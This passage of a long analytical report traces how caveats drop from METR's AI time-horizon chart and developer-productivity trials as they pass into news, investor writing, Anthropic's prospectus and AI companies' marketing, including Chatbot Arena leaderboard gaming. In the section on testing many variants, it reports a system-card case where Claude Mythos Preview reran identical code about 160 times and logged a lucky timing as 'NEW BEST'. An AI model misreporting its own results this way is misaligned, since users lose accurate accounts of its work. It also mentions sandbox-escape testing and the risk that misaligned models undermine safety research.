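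METR's blog post served as a press release, and its title and conclusion left out the software caveat, as did the social media posts that followed. The press release comparison fits the 50% success rate less well, because METR explained it in the body of the post and specified it again for Mythos. The last column of the table shows that some exaggeration starts after a careful release, and most of the loss of the 50% caveat seems to have happened at that stage.

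### Theories of the loss

Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how scientific claims lose their qualifications in *Laboratory Life* (1979), which draws on Latour's two years in a hormone laboratory at the Salk Institute. They arranged statements on a scale that starts with conjectures, followed by claims that come with remarks about the evidence, and then claims that name whoever reported them. Next come the plain assertions of a textbook, and last the things that specialists take for granted and never mention. Latour and Woolgar called the qualifying words "modalities" and argued that a statement becomes a fact by losing them.

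The doubling time has moved along much of this scale. The phrase "if these results generalize" comments on the evidence, news stories credit the trend to METR, and a quiz treats it as an established fact. But in *Laboratory Life* it is mostly rival specialists who drop the qualifications, once they can no longer find grounds for doubt. With METR's chart, non-specialists dropped qualifications while specialists were still adding them. METR (2026) published Kwa's list of limitations ten months after the paper, and the warning about 16 hours came later still.

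The theory also fits some caveats better than others. Dropping "probably" from a sentence states the same claim with more confidence, whereas a time horizon without its "50%" is a different claim, because the success rate is part of what the number means.

Latour later used the term "immutable mobiles" for maps, tables, graphs and other records that people can carry from place to place without changing them. He thought these gave science much of its power, because someone at a desk could combine observations from all over the world. The image of METR's chart fits this description, since every copy is identical to the original. But when METR revises its estimates, copies with the old numbers stay in circulation, and readers cannot tell from the image that a newer version exists.

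In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers who produced accuracy figures knew how much could be wrong with them. People who supported the missile programme and used the figures without producing them had the fewest doubts. Doubt rose again among people further from the work, such as supporters of rival weapons. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle.

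Much of the reaction to METR's chart follows this pattern. Kwa warns that people overstate the precision of the horizons, and Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the New York Times that she did not know how long the trend would last. One step removed from METR, the AI safety community "makes huge updates in timelines, and research priorities" because of the chart, according to the forum post *How to game the METR plot*. Nathan Witkin, a researcher further removed from METR, judged its evaluation to be "a hair's breadth from being totally useless".

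Some of METR's own staff do not fit MacKenzie's account. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) quotes a METR researcher who told old college friends that he was very confident the future would be "totally insane and chaotic". When the New York Times asked METR's researchers how likely it was that AI would begin rapidly improving itself during 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to about 10%. People close to a measurement can doubt its accuracy and still feel sure about where the trend leads. Myanna Lahsen found in 2005 that some climate modellers were more confident in their models than MacKenzie's account would predict. The trough probably describes confidence in METR's numbers better than confidence in their implications, and the evidence for it here is a handful of quotations.

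The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry put more weight on what users want. For *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), she studied how experts built international indicators of human rights, violence against women and human trafficking. The experts knew how much compromise and guesswork went into each number, but that knowledge faded as the numbers spread, because officials and campaigners wanted simple answers that they could compare across countries. METR's chart meets a similar demand with a single line in familiar units. Thompson likewise calls the vertical axis complicated and offers a simpler description "for now". Merry's experts often worked out their compromises in meetings that few outsiders saw, but METR published its caveats, so demand for a simple answer explains more of this case than hidden technical work does.

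### A result that sceptics repeated

METR's trial of AI coding tools is a test of whether enthusiasm for AI fully explains why caveats drop out. If it did, caveats would survive on results that disappoint enthusiasts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had contributed for an average of five years to open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks on those projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each one, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two Claude models from that period.

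The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Because many of the causes were specific to this setting, they warned that the result did not mean AI was useless in other realistic work, or that later models would fail to help these developers.

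METR (2025) later explained how it chose the wording for the main chart. It considered making the developers' overestimate the headline, because the evidence for that was stronger and more likely to hold in other settings. But it decided that this would play down a real slowdown, which was also in some tension with its own time-horizon research. So it led with the slowdown and put as much context as it could in the title and subtitle.

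Accounts of the study still left out its context. The blog Birchtree, in *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, described the study as showing that "developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who didn't". This omits the developers' experience, their familiarity with the projects and the age of the tools. It also implies that the study compared two groups of developers, when the same developers worked both with and without AI. The New York Times reported that sceptics had seized on the trial as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype, and its own summary also left out the small sample and the unusual setting.

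METR's two results are compatible when their caveats are included. The time horizon compares AI with people who are new to a project, on tasks that a program can score. The trial measured whether AI helped people who knew their projects well and whose work had to satisfy other maintainers. An AI could do better than a newcomer and still slow down an expert who has to explain the project to it and check its output. If the caveats are dropped, the results seem to contradict each other, and people can quote whichever one supports their view.

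Caveats also dropped out as people repeated the results of the follow-up study, which pointed to a speedup instead. METR (2026) began the experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits, who completed more than 800 tasks. AI cut the returning developers' time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer, so both intervals include zero effect.

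METR thought even these estimates were unreliable, and called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any improvement. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those it surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The missing people and tasks were probably those AI helped most, so METR believed the true benefit was likely larger than it had measured.

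Social media users turned this into a finding that AI raised productivity by 18%. Bowley (2026) objected in *METR's developer productivity research*, "That's not what the article says." The posts had chosen the more favourable of two estimates and dropped its interval. They had also confused time saved with productivity, since a developer who needs 18% less time per task completes about 22% more tasks per hour. The New York Times made a similar leap when it reported that METR now put the real effect at "probably a speedup of about 20%". Bowley somewhat overstated the opposite case by writing that developers would no longer work without AI, whereas METR believed that this problem affected a minority of developers and tasks.

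### Who should have kept the caveats

METR states the conditions in the abstract, and Kwa's note goes through the common misreadings one by one, so METR could reasonably argue that a reader who ignores them has made an avoidable mistake. Yet the New York Times reporter still wrote "reliably", even though he had direct access to the researchers.

METR designs its charts knowing that people will share them alone. It wrote about the developer trial that there was a reasonable chance that "many or most viewers would not engage beyond observing the graph itself". Those viewers would miss any caveat that appeared only in the paper. METR also accepted some blame for misreadings of its time-horizon blog post. Many people had taken the post's claims to cover all tasks, and METR wished it had been clearer there that they covered only software tasks a program can score.

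Refusing to publish short summaries would probably make matters worse because, as METR argues, less informed and less careful people would write them instead. So METR has a duty to put the most important conditions in the chart and headline, and those who repeat the figure have a duty to keep them. Clear labelling is not enough on its own, since the developer trial's result lost its caveats even though its chart was well labelled.

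METR's November 2026 update suggests that a caveat can also survive by becoming a research finding. Kinniment and colleagues limited the claim in their title to capabilities relevant to AI research and development, and they also tested models on work that needs judgment. Earlier retellings had almost always dropped the fourth caveat, but journalists could now report it as a result. Newsroom America's headline included both the gains on "verifiable tasks" and the lag on judgment. The article, a summary of an MIT Technology Review story, omitted the 50% success rate and gave the original doubling time as four months instead of seven.

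## Use by investors and in securities filings

Investors want to know which companies will gain or lose as AI improves, and how soon. They cannot read this directly from METR's chart. When Kwa and colleagues announced the trend, they wrote that AI capabilities were clearly rising fast "in some sense" but that it was unclear "how this corresponds to real-world impact". Investors have to fill that gap with other evidence or assumptions. Sequoia Capital, the fund manager Baillie Gifford and the investment bank Morgan Stanley all tried to do so in 2026.

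### Sequoia's 30 minutes

Sequoia Capital published its essay in January 2026 and states its standpoint openly ("We are investors"). It keeps two of the seven caveats by specifying that its dates are for tasks "that take human experts" a day, a year or a century, and that they apply "if we trace out the exponential". It also acknowledges that agents "hallucinate, lose context" and sometimes go in the wrong direction.

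Sequoia leaves out the success rate and the fact that METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. It also describes what agents do as "navigating ambiguity", and illustrates this with an agent that takes 31 minutes to find one promising candidate for a vaguely described job. METR, however, designs its tasks to be as unambiguous as possible. Sequoia then lists companies in medicine, law, recruiting and chip design whose agents a customer can already "hire", without saying which of them it has invested in.

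Sequoia does not show its arithmetic, but two of its numbers are enough to reconstruct it. It estimates that agents can now work reliably for about 30 minutes, and it uses a doubling time of about seven months. Assume a working day of 8 hours, a working year of 2,000 hours and a century of 200,000 hours. For the day:

log₂(480 minutes / 30 minutes) = 4 doublings

4 doublings × 7 months = 28 months

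Counting from January 2026, that gives May 2028. The table repeats the calculation for the longer tasks and for the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings from 30 minutes | Date at 7 months | Date at 3.6 months | Sequoia's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 4 | May 2028 | March 2027 | 2028 |
| A year | 12 | January 2033 | August 2029 | 2034 |
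| A century | 18.6 | November 2036 | August 2031 | 2037 |

The dates based on a seven-month doubling time are close to Sequoia's. The faster rate, which Sequoia could not have known in January, brings the date for day-long tasks forward by 14 months, year-long tasks by almost three and a half years, and century-long tasks by more than five years. The most distant date moves furthest because each extra doubling adds the same error. Even the confidence interval for the doubling time in METR's original paper, 166 to 240 days, gives a date for century-long tasks anywhere between 2034 and 2038. That range assumes that the trend holds for tasks more than 6,000 times as long as the longest in METR's suite at the time.

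The dates also depend on the starting point. In January 2026 the newest model on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Starting from that horizon would bring all three dates forward by nearly two years.

Sequoia may have started from an 80% horizon instead, which would explain the word "reliably", although it would still mean failing one task in five. METR's 50% horizons have been between four and about eleven times as long as its 80% horizons, so the 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 was probably between 26 and 72 minutes. In that case, Sequoia's starting point would be cautious, and the seven-month doubling time would also be appropriate, since Kwa and colleagues found almost the same trend at 80%.

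On a less favourable reading, Sequoia took the time an agent spends running and extended it with a trend measured in human working time. "Work reliably for ~30 minutes" sounds like running time, as in the recruiting example. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so half an hour of an agent's time could correspond to two hours or more of human work.

### Baillie Gifford's two-month doubling

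Baillie Gifford's *Enter AI agents* (2026), a long article for clients, follows METR's own account much more closely. It says that the best models can do software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, "succeeding about half the time", but that at 80% reliability the figure is just over an hour. Most news stories about the chart never mention how much the figure depends on the success rate.

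The article is less accurate about METR's tasks, which are discrete and predefined like those in standard benchmarks, though many are longer. Baillie Gifford criticises standard benchmarks for testing "discrete, predefined tasks" and presents METR's measure as a better reflection of sustained, real-world work.

| Caveat | Sequoia Capital | Baillie Gifford |
|---|---|---|
| Hours are human hours | Yes in the forecast, unclear in "~30 minutes" | Yes |
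| Success rate | No ("reliably") | Yes, 50% and 80% |
| Mostly software | No | Yes |
| Self-contained tasks that a program scores | Reversed ("navigating ambiguity") | No |
| Timed people had little context | No | No |
| Wide uncertainty for single models | No | No |
| Forecast needs the trend to continue | Yes | Gives no dated forecast |

The missing uncertainty affects the most striking claim in Baillie Gifford's article, that the doubling time fell from seven months to three and that the latest points on the curve indicate two. METR's shortest published estimate at the time was 89 days. Joining just two points, Opus 4.5 (November 2025, 4 hours 49 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026, 12 hours), gives a doubling time of roughly two months, since the increase is 1.3 doublings in about two and a half months.

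Kwa could not choose between 3.5 and 6.5 hours for Opus 4.5. Those values would give doubling times of 1.4 and 2.8 months, so the two data points can't support a figure as exact as two months.

The article's comparison over a longer period shows slower growth. Baillie Gifford says the 50% horizon was about four minutes three years earlier. Growth from four minutes to 12 hours is 7.5 doublings in 36 months, or one every 4.8 months. The 80% horizon rose from about one minute to a little over an hour, or roughly one doubling every six months. The six-month figure is probably more relevant to a company that needs dependable agents.

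Baillie Gifford uses the trend toward longer time horizons to argue that demand for chips will grow. An agent calls the model again at each step, so half an hour of work can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But a longer time horizon is weak evidence for this argument, because it measures how long tasks take people, not how many tokens an agent uses. A better model might even finish the same task in fewer steps.

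Customer spending gives the firm stronger evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by 6 April 2026. The chief executive of a company in Baillie Gifford's portfolio said that some of his engineers spent more on tokens than they earned.

Baillie Gifford would benefit if readers agreed with its article. The firm holds Anthropic for clients who can own private companies. Nvidia is one of the largest positions in the strategy the article describes, and the firm had recently bought more. It discloses both holdings, and the small print classifies the article as advertising under Swiss law, not as independent research.

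### Morgan Stanley and UBS

Morgan Stanley's analysts often describe the growth of AI capabilities without giving a checkable figure. Byrd, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping AI's Rate of Change*, classify about 3,600 stocks by how AI is likely to affect them. They write that a leap in "intelligence and task length capacity" reinforces their conviction that models will keep improving rapidly. "Task length" resembles METR's measure, but the passage gives no number, success rate or evaluator, so readers cannot apply most of the seven caveats to it.

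In March 2026, Morgan Stanley's researchers highlighted Elon Musk's belief that using ten times as much computing power for training doubles a model's "intelligence", according to *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A month later Stephen Byrd, the bank's head of thematic research, called the same ratio "a very clear scaling law" in the podcast *AI's Next Big Leap* (Wigg and Byrd, 2026). He concluded that this was good for companies that build AI infrastructure.

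Byrd does not explain what he means by twice the capability. He cannot mean twice the time horizon, because a seven-month doubling time would then require developers to increase training compute about 50-fold every year, and a 3.6-month doubling time more than 2,000-fold. Critics can at least test claims made in METR's hours, although hours are an imperfect unit.

Morgan Stanley's report carries a notice that the bank "does and seeks to do business with" the companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. By October, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were leading the 22 banks underwriting Anthropic's share offering (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The February research came eight months before that filing, so the offering is evidence of what the bank stood to gain from enthusiasm about AI, but it is not evidence that anyone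 altered the analysis.

*Every Bulge Bracket Bank Agrees on AI*, Dubach's review of 12 bank reports, found that UBS cited the seven-month doubling trend, connected it with progress towards human-level AI, and went straight on to what investors should buy. Dubach found it strange that the bank wrote as if such progress "carries no risk premium at all". A risk premium is the extra return investors demand for taking on a risk. None of the 12 reports discussed AI safety, which is METR's reason for tracking the trend. An investor who believes the trend has a reason to consider AI safety too.

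### Anthropic's prospectus

Before a company can sell shares to the American public for the first time, it has to register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called an S-1, which includes the prospectus for investors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 describe threats to the business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic tells investors in the filing that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It considers this a danger because misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. The company also warns that it may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are.

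In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core business strategy in Anthropic's filing. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without this strategy, and he thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business.

Anthropic made the statement about its safety threshold a week later, in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Rijo quotes the new risk factor, in which Anthropic says that internal estimates and expectations for future models "indicate that we may imminently meet" the definition of dramatically accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

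Anthropic uses that definition to trigger precautions, but a prospective shareholder can read it as a forecast that the company's own models will soon make its products improve at least twice as fast as before. Since Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends on closing the loop, meeting the safety threshold would be a sign that the strategy is working.

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress without faster growth in computing power would require research methods to improve roughly two to three times as fast, since capabilities depend on both. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to become about four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the speedup in methods. Few companies preparing to sell shares could suggest a comparable gain in their staff's productivity,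 though Cotra calls such estimates very uncertain.

The threshold does not measure whether customers will pay for the faster progress. In the same amendment, Anthropic reported a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. One of the main causes was $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice. Anthropic also disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It placed the warning among the risk factors, where companies disclose bad news partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is hard to call advertising. Investors could still take it as reassurance that Anthropic will have products worth that spending.

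### What the law requires

Companies have good reason under US law to word forward-looking statements carefully. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many of these statements from private lawsuits if the company attaches meaningful warnings, but the protection does not cover initial public offerings. Courts can still reject a claim over a forecast in an offering's prospectus if the prospectus gave specific enough warnings about it.

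Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of an important fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a company may be liable for a sincere opinion, such as an estimate, if it leaves out facts about the basis for that opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. SEC rules also require companies to disclose the main risks of the investment and any known trends likely to affect their results.

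The word "may" could matter because a federal appeals court has ruled, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. Three days after the amendment, METR published a redacted report, from which Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If Anthropic's own evidence had clearly shown this, "may imminently meet" would have been too weak. But the threshold's definition leaves room for judgment about what caused the acceleration, and Anthropic can still revise the wording before the registration takes effect.

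The SEC does not vouch for any of these statements, and the prospectus cover says that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. Section 11 does not cover Sequoia's essay or Baillie Gifford's article because neither is part of a registration statement, although general laws against fraud still apply to investment firms. Sequoia, which faces less legal risk from a wrong forecast, gave a date for a century of work, while Anthropic's warning contains no figure. Strict liability may therefore make companies vaguer about capabilities, even though investors would learn more from a figure stated with its conditions.

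### How a formula changed the options market

If enough investors act on a capability trend, their money could help the trend continue. The best-known financial example of this effect, called performativity, comes from the options market. A basic option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, based on the current share price, the fixed price, the time remaining, the interest rate and how much the share price fluctuates. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year.

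Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo told the history of that exchange in *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), drawing on interviews with participants. At first, option prices often differed widely from the formula. Then traders began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor. They bought options priced below the formula and sold those priced above it, which pushed market prices towards the formula. By the later 1970s, market prices closely matched it.

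Traders' use of the formula only partly explains why option prices came to match it. Trading also became cheaper and faster, which brought the market closer to the formula's simplified assumptions. The formula also helped supporters of the exchange defend options against the charge that they were a form of gambling. After the stock market crash of October 1987, however, option prices moved away from the original formula in a pattern that has persisted.

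METR's trend lacks the mechanism that made the option-pricing formula so effective. Traders could profit whenever an option's price strayed from the formula, and their trades helped push the price back, but nobody profits by pushing a model's time horizon back to the trend line. A capability trend would have to influence capabilities more slowly, by persuading investors to pay for data centres that developers then use to train better models. To demonstrate this, a researcher would need to show that the trend changed what investors funded, and that AI companies' revenue would not have attracted the same money anyway.

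### Looking for an effect on share prices

Economists use event studies to test whether news moves prices. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the rest of the market. They then check whether its return just after an announcement differs from that pattern by more than its usual random variation.

METR's figures suit this method because METR often publishes them some time after a model's release, so a study could separate the reaction to the measurement from the reaction to the model. For example, Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but METR did not add it to the chart until 19 December. METR's curve-fitting correction of 3 March 2026 would be a better test, because it lowered recent horizons although no model had changed, so any reaction would have been to the figure itself. Finding no reaction would be less conclusive, since investors may have thought the correction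 too small to matter.

Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Baillie Gifford published accounts of the 2026 fall in software shares, but none includes such a test. Software shares fell by more than 20% in the first three months of the year. Goldman Sachs' *Which Software Companies Will Benefit from AI?* (2026), dated 18 February, said that announcements of platforms for coordinating many AI agents had helped to trigger the fall. Share prices had implied medium-term revenue growth of 15% to 20% at their recent peak, but implied only 5% to 10% after the fall.

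Byrd and colleagues had already called the fall "broad and largely indiscriminate" on 11 February. METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so that estimate cannot have started the sell-off, though it was behind much of the later talk of acceleration. Earlier figures might have made investors more nervous about AI agents, but Goldman's explanation is about products that could replace existing software.

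Nvidia's share price also suggests that investors were not trading on METR's chart in the way Baillie Gifford recommends. If AI's ability to complete longer tasks increases demand for chips, Nvidia's shares should have risen as those of software companies fell. Instead, they lost about 10% in February and March, and Baillie Gifford called the market's behaviour inconsistent. Investors may have doubted that longer tasks would increase demand for chips, or had other worries about the company.

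Byrd and colleagues find that companies' shares outperformed the world market if the bank's analysts had raised their assessments of both the company's exposure to AI and AI's importance to the case for investing in it. But the comparison starts in June 2024, and the analysts seem to have made these changes around the middle of 2025, after some of the gains. They may have raised their assessments of companies whose shares were already doing well. The study also measures analysts' opinions about companies, which can change without any new capability figure.

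### Deciding and justifying

None of the three firms shows that it would have made a different choice on any particular trade if METR's numbers had been different.

Baillie Gifford comes closest to linking an investment decision to METR's chart. It says the advances of late 2025 led it to raise its expectations for AI, and it cites the chart as part of the evidence for those advances. But it relies at least as much on what executives told it and on Anthropic's revenue. It attributes its reduced holding in Workday, a maker of business software, to the company's per-user pricing and to a founder who had not been fully engaged for several years. Byrd and colleagues say that longer tasks *reinforce* their conviction, which suggests that they already held it. Sequoia uses the trend to encourage founders and does not link it to any of its own investments.

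Investors in AI companies also want to know many things that a time horizon does not measure. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, analysts scored the company in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). They wrote that the shares would carry a risk premium unless Anthropic had a credible "multivendor strategy" for the years after 2029. Their governance score could fall anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, depending on what the filing revealed about who controlled the company.

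A figure can affect investment even when it is used only to justify a decision. Fund managers have to persuade clients to stay invested, and a steep curve from a nonprofit that sells no shares is more convincing than their own enthusiasm. The options formula was useful to its supporters for a similar reason, apart from the prices it gave. To find out whether METR's figures shape investors' decisions or only justify them, a researcher would need to see the valuation models that investors used before they bought. If a time horizon was one of the inputs, METR's correction in March 2026 should have changed the valuation.

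## Use in AI companies' marketing

When a leading AI company launches a model, it usually publishes at least two accounts of what the model can do. The system card is a long technical report on the model's abilities and safety. The launch announcement is a web page for customers, journalists and investors. The two often draw on the same tests, so a reader can compare them to see which caveats the company kept in the announcement.

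### Two accounts of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave access to companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities".

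The announcement cites one hacking benchmark, CyberGym, to support Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the test gives a model a description of a known flaw in an open-source program, which the model has to reproduce. With one attempt at each of 1,507 flaws, Mythos Preview reproduced 83% and Opus 4.6 reproduced 67%. Since the flaws were already known and described to the model, the score is weak evidence of its ability to find new ones.

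| Point | System card | Announcement (main text) |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym describes each flaw to the model | Yes | No |
| Simulated company networks had no active defenders | Yes | No |
| The model failed on one simulated network and could not break out of a well-configured sandbox | Yes | No |
| Human steering | "Minimal" | None for nearly all the flaws found |
| Comparison with people | An estimate that one test would take an expert over 10 hours | "All but the most skilled humans" |

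Another test, reported only in the system card, shows how much the conditions can matter. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The 250 trials ran without the protective layer that normally isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so success did not mean that the model could take over an ordinary user's machine. Nearly every successful run also used the same two bugs, so the test provided much less independent evidence than 250 trials normally would. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

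The announcement refers readers to the system card, and its best evidence is the real flaws the model found rather than a benchmark. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and the developers have since fixed it. Anthropic reported thousands of other serious flaws, but for many it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Anthropic can use the hash to prove later that it already had the details, but outsiders can't use it to judge how serious a flaw is.

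System cards are also promotional, though they have more room than other marketing material to report failures. The abstract of one Anthropic system card describes "a striking leap in scores". In a later card, Anthropic again said its newest models had the strongest hacking abilities of any it had released.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a high Chatbot Arena score from a version of the model that differed from the one it gave the public. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which went straight to second place. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the ranking puzzled users, who did not find Maverick better than models ranked below it.

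Meta's announcement attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". That caveat is accurate, but readers would understand why it mattered only if they knew that this version was not the one on offer.

Differences between versions also confused the debate about Mythos Preview. Some outside testers used an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. In this case, people who relied on the early results underestimated the product.

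### Choosing the tests and the set-up

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of what a benchmark score contains:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here s is the score, q is the model's real quality, and B is the benchmark's validity. Systematic error, such as the advantage a model gains from training on the test's questions, is ξ. Random error is ε, and it matters more as validity falls. A company can raise s by improving q, increasing ξ, or picking out a result with a lucky ε. Esposito and Zhang do not measure how much each source contributes to any real score.

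The easiest way for a company to get a better number is to choose which tests to report. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a composite index built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and warns that a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Using the index, it estimated that its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the trend. A company can also choose which rivals to include in its comparisons. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 80% on a test of searching very long texts, against 38.7% for Opus 4.6, but that Anthropic published no result for Google's Gemini model.

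The number of attempts can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of about 15 hacking benchmarks. Some count only the first attempt, while OpenAI scores some of its tests by whether the model succeeds at least once in 12 or 16 attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in 12 is:

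1 − 0.8¹² = 93%

The 93% figure matters to an attacker who can easily retry, while a customer who needs the job done the first time cares about the 20%. An advertisement that gives either number without the scoring rule tells the reader very little.

Published scores for the same model also change. The Mythos Preview system card gave Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 67%, but Epoch AI uses 74%, from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6's successor. If Mythos Preview's score stayed at 83%, its lead would shrink from 16 points to nine. But whatever raised Opus 4.6's score might also raise Mythos Preview's, so scores can only be safely compared between models tested in the same way.

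### Testing many variants

The Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which the model recorded a lucky measurement as an improvement. A user had asked it to make a program faster. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in search of a favourable measurement. Its notes gave a typical time of about 7.58 microseconds. It recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", even though the program had not become any faster.

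A company can enter many variants of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, using records of two million comparisons that covered 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4 and that Google tested 10 private models between January and March 2025. It found no private tests by academic laboratories.

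Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. Each AI model i has a strength π, and the probability that it beats model j is:

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The website converts these strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The method assumes that each rating comes from an unbiased sample of votes. If a company picks the highest of several ratings, that assumption fails, because the highest rating probably reflects luck as well as quality.

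To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model made by Cohere, where many of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different candidates for another Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A simulation suggested larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

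LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the 17-point gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to every provider, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

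The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, identifies the main weakness in the simulation. Singh and colleagues chose how widely to spread the variants' scores, and this choice determined the gain. The simulation also mixed the effects of luck in the voting and real differences between variants.

In the experiment with identical copies, the margin of error was about 21 points. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. LMArena gets a smaller figure because more votes narrow the margin. Luck alone therefore gives a modest advantage, but one large enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

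Real differences between variants could add more. LMArena doesn't see this as a problem because it considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that letting companies choose the best of dozens of variants and hide the rest rewards gaming and deprives the public of useful information. LMArena's defence also depends on the winning variant being better in general. Maverick's conversational version is a reason to doubt that it is, since a variant might win only because it is better at pleasing the site's voters.

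LMArena promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes, if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The extra votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but the policy does not reveal the other variants' scores, which Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish permanently.

### Training for the test

Companies that enter models on Chatbot Arena receive its users' questions, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. New questions often resemble old ones, and 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

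"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the possible benefit of training on Chatbot Arena data by training three versions of a small model on the same amount of data, with a different share from the arena in each. It tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark.

| Share of training data from the arena | ArenaHard, wins against a Llama model | MMLU score |
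|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In the experiment, the win rate on arena questions more than doubled, while general knowledge did not improve. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by an AI model, so the result does not show that a model's rating on the live site would rise as much. This is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that training can improve one kind of score without improving another.

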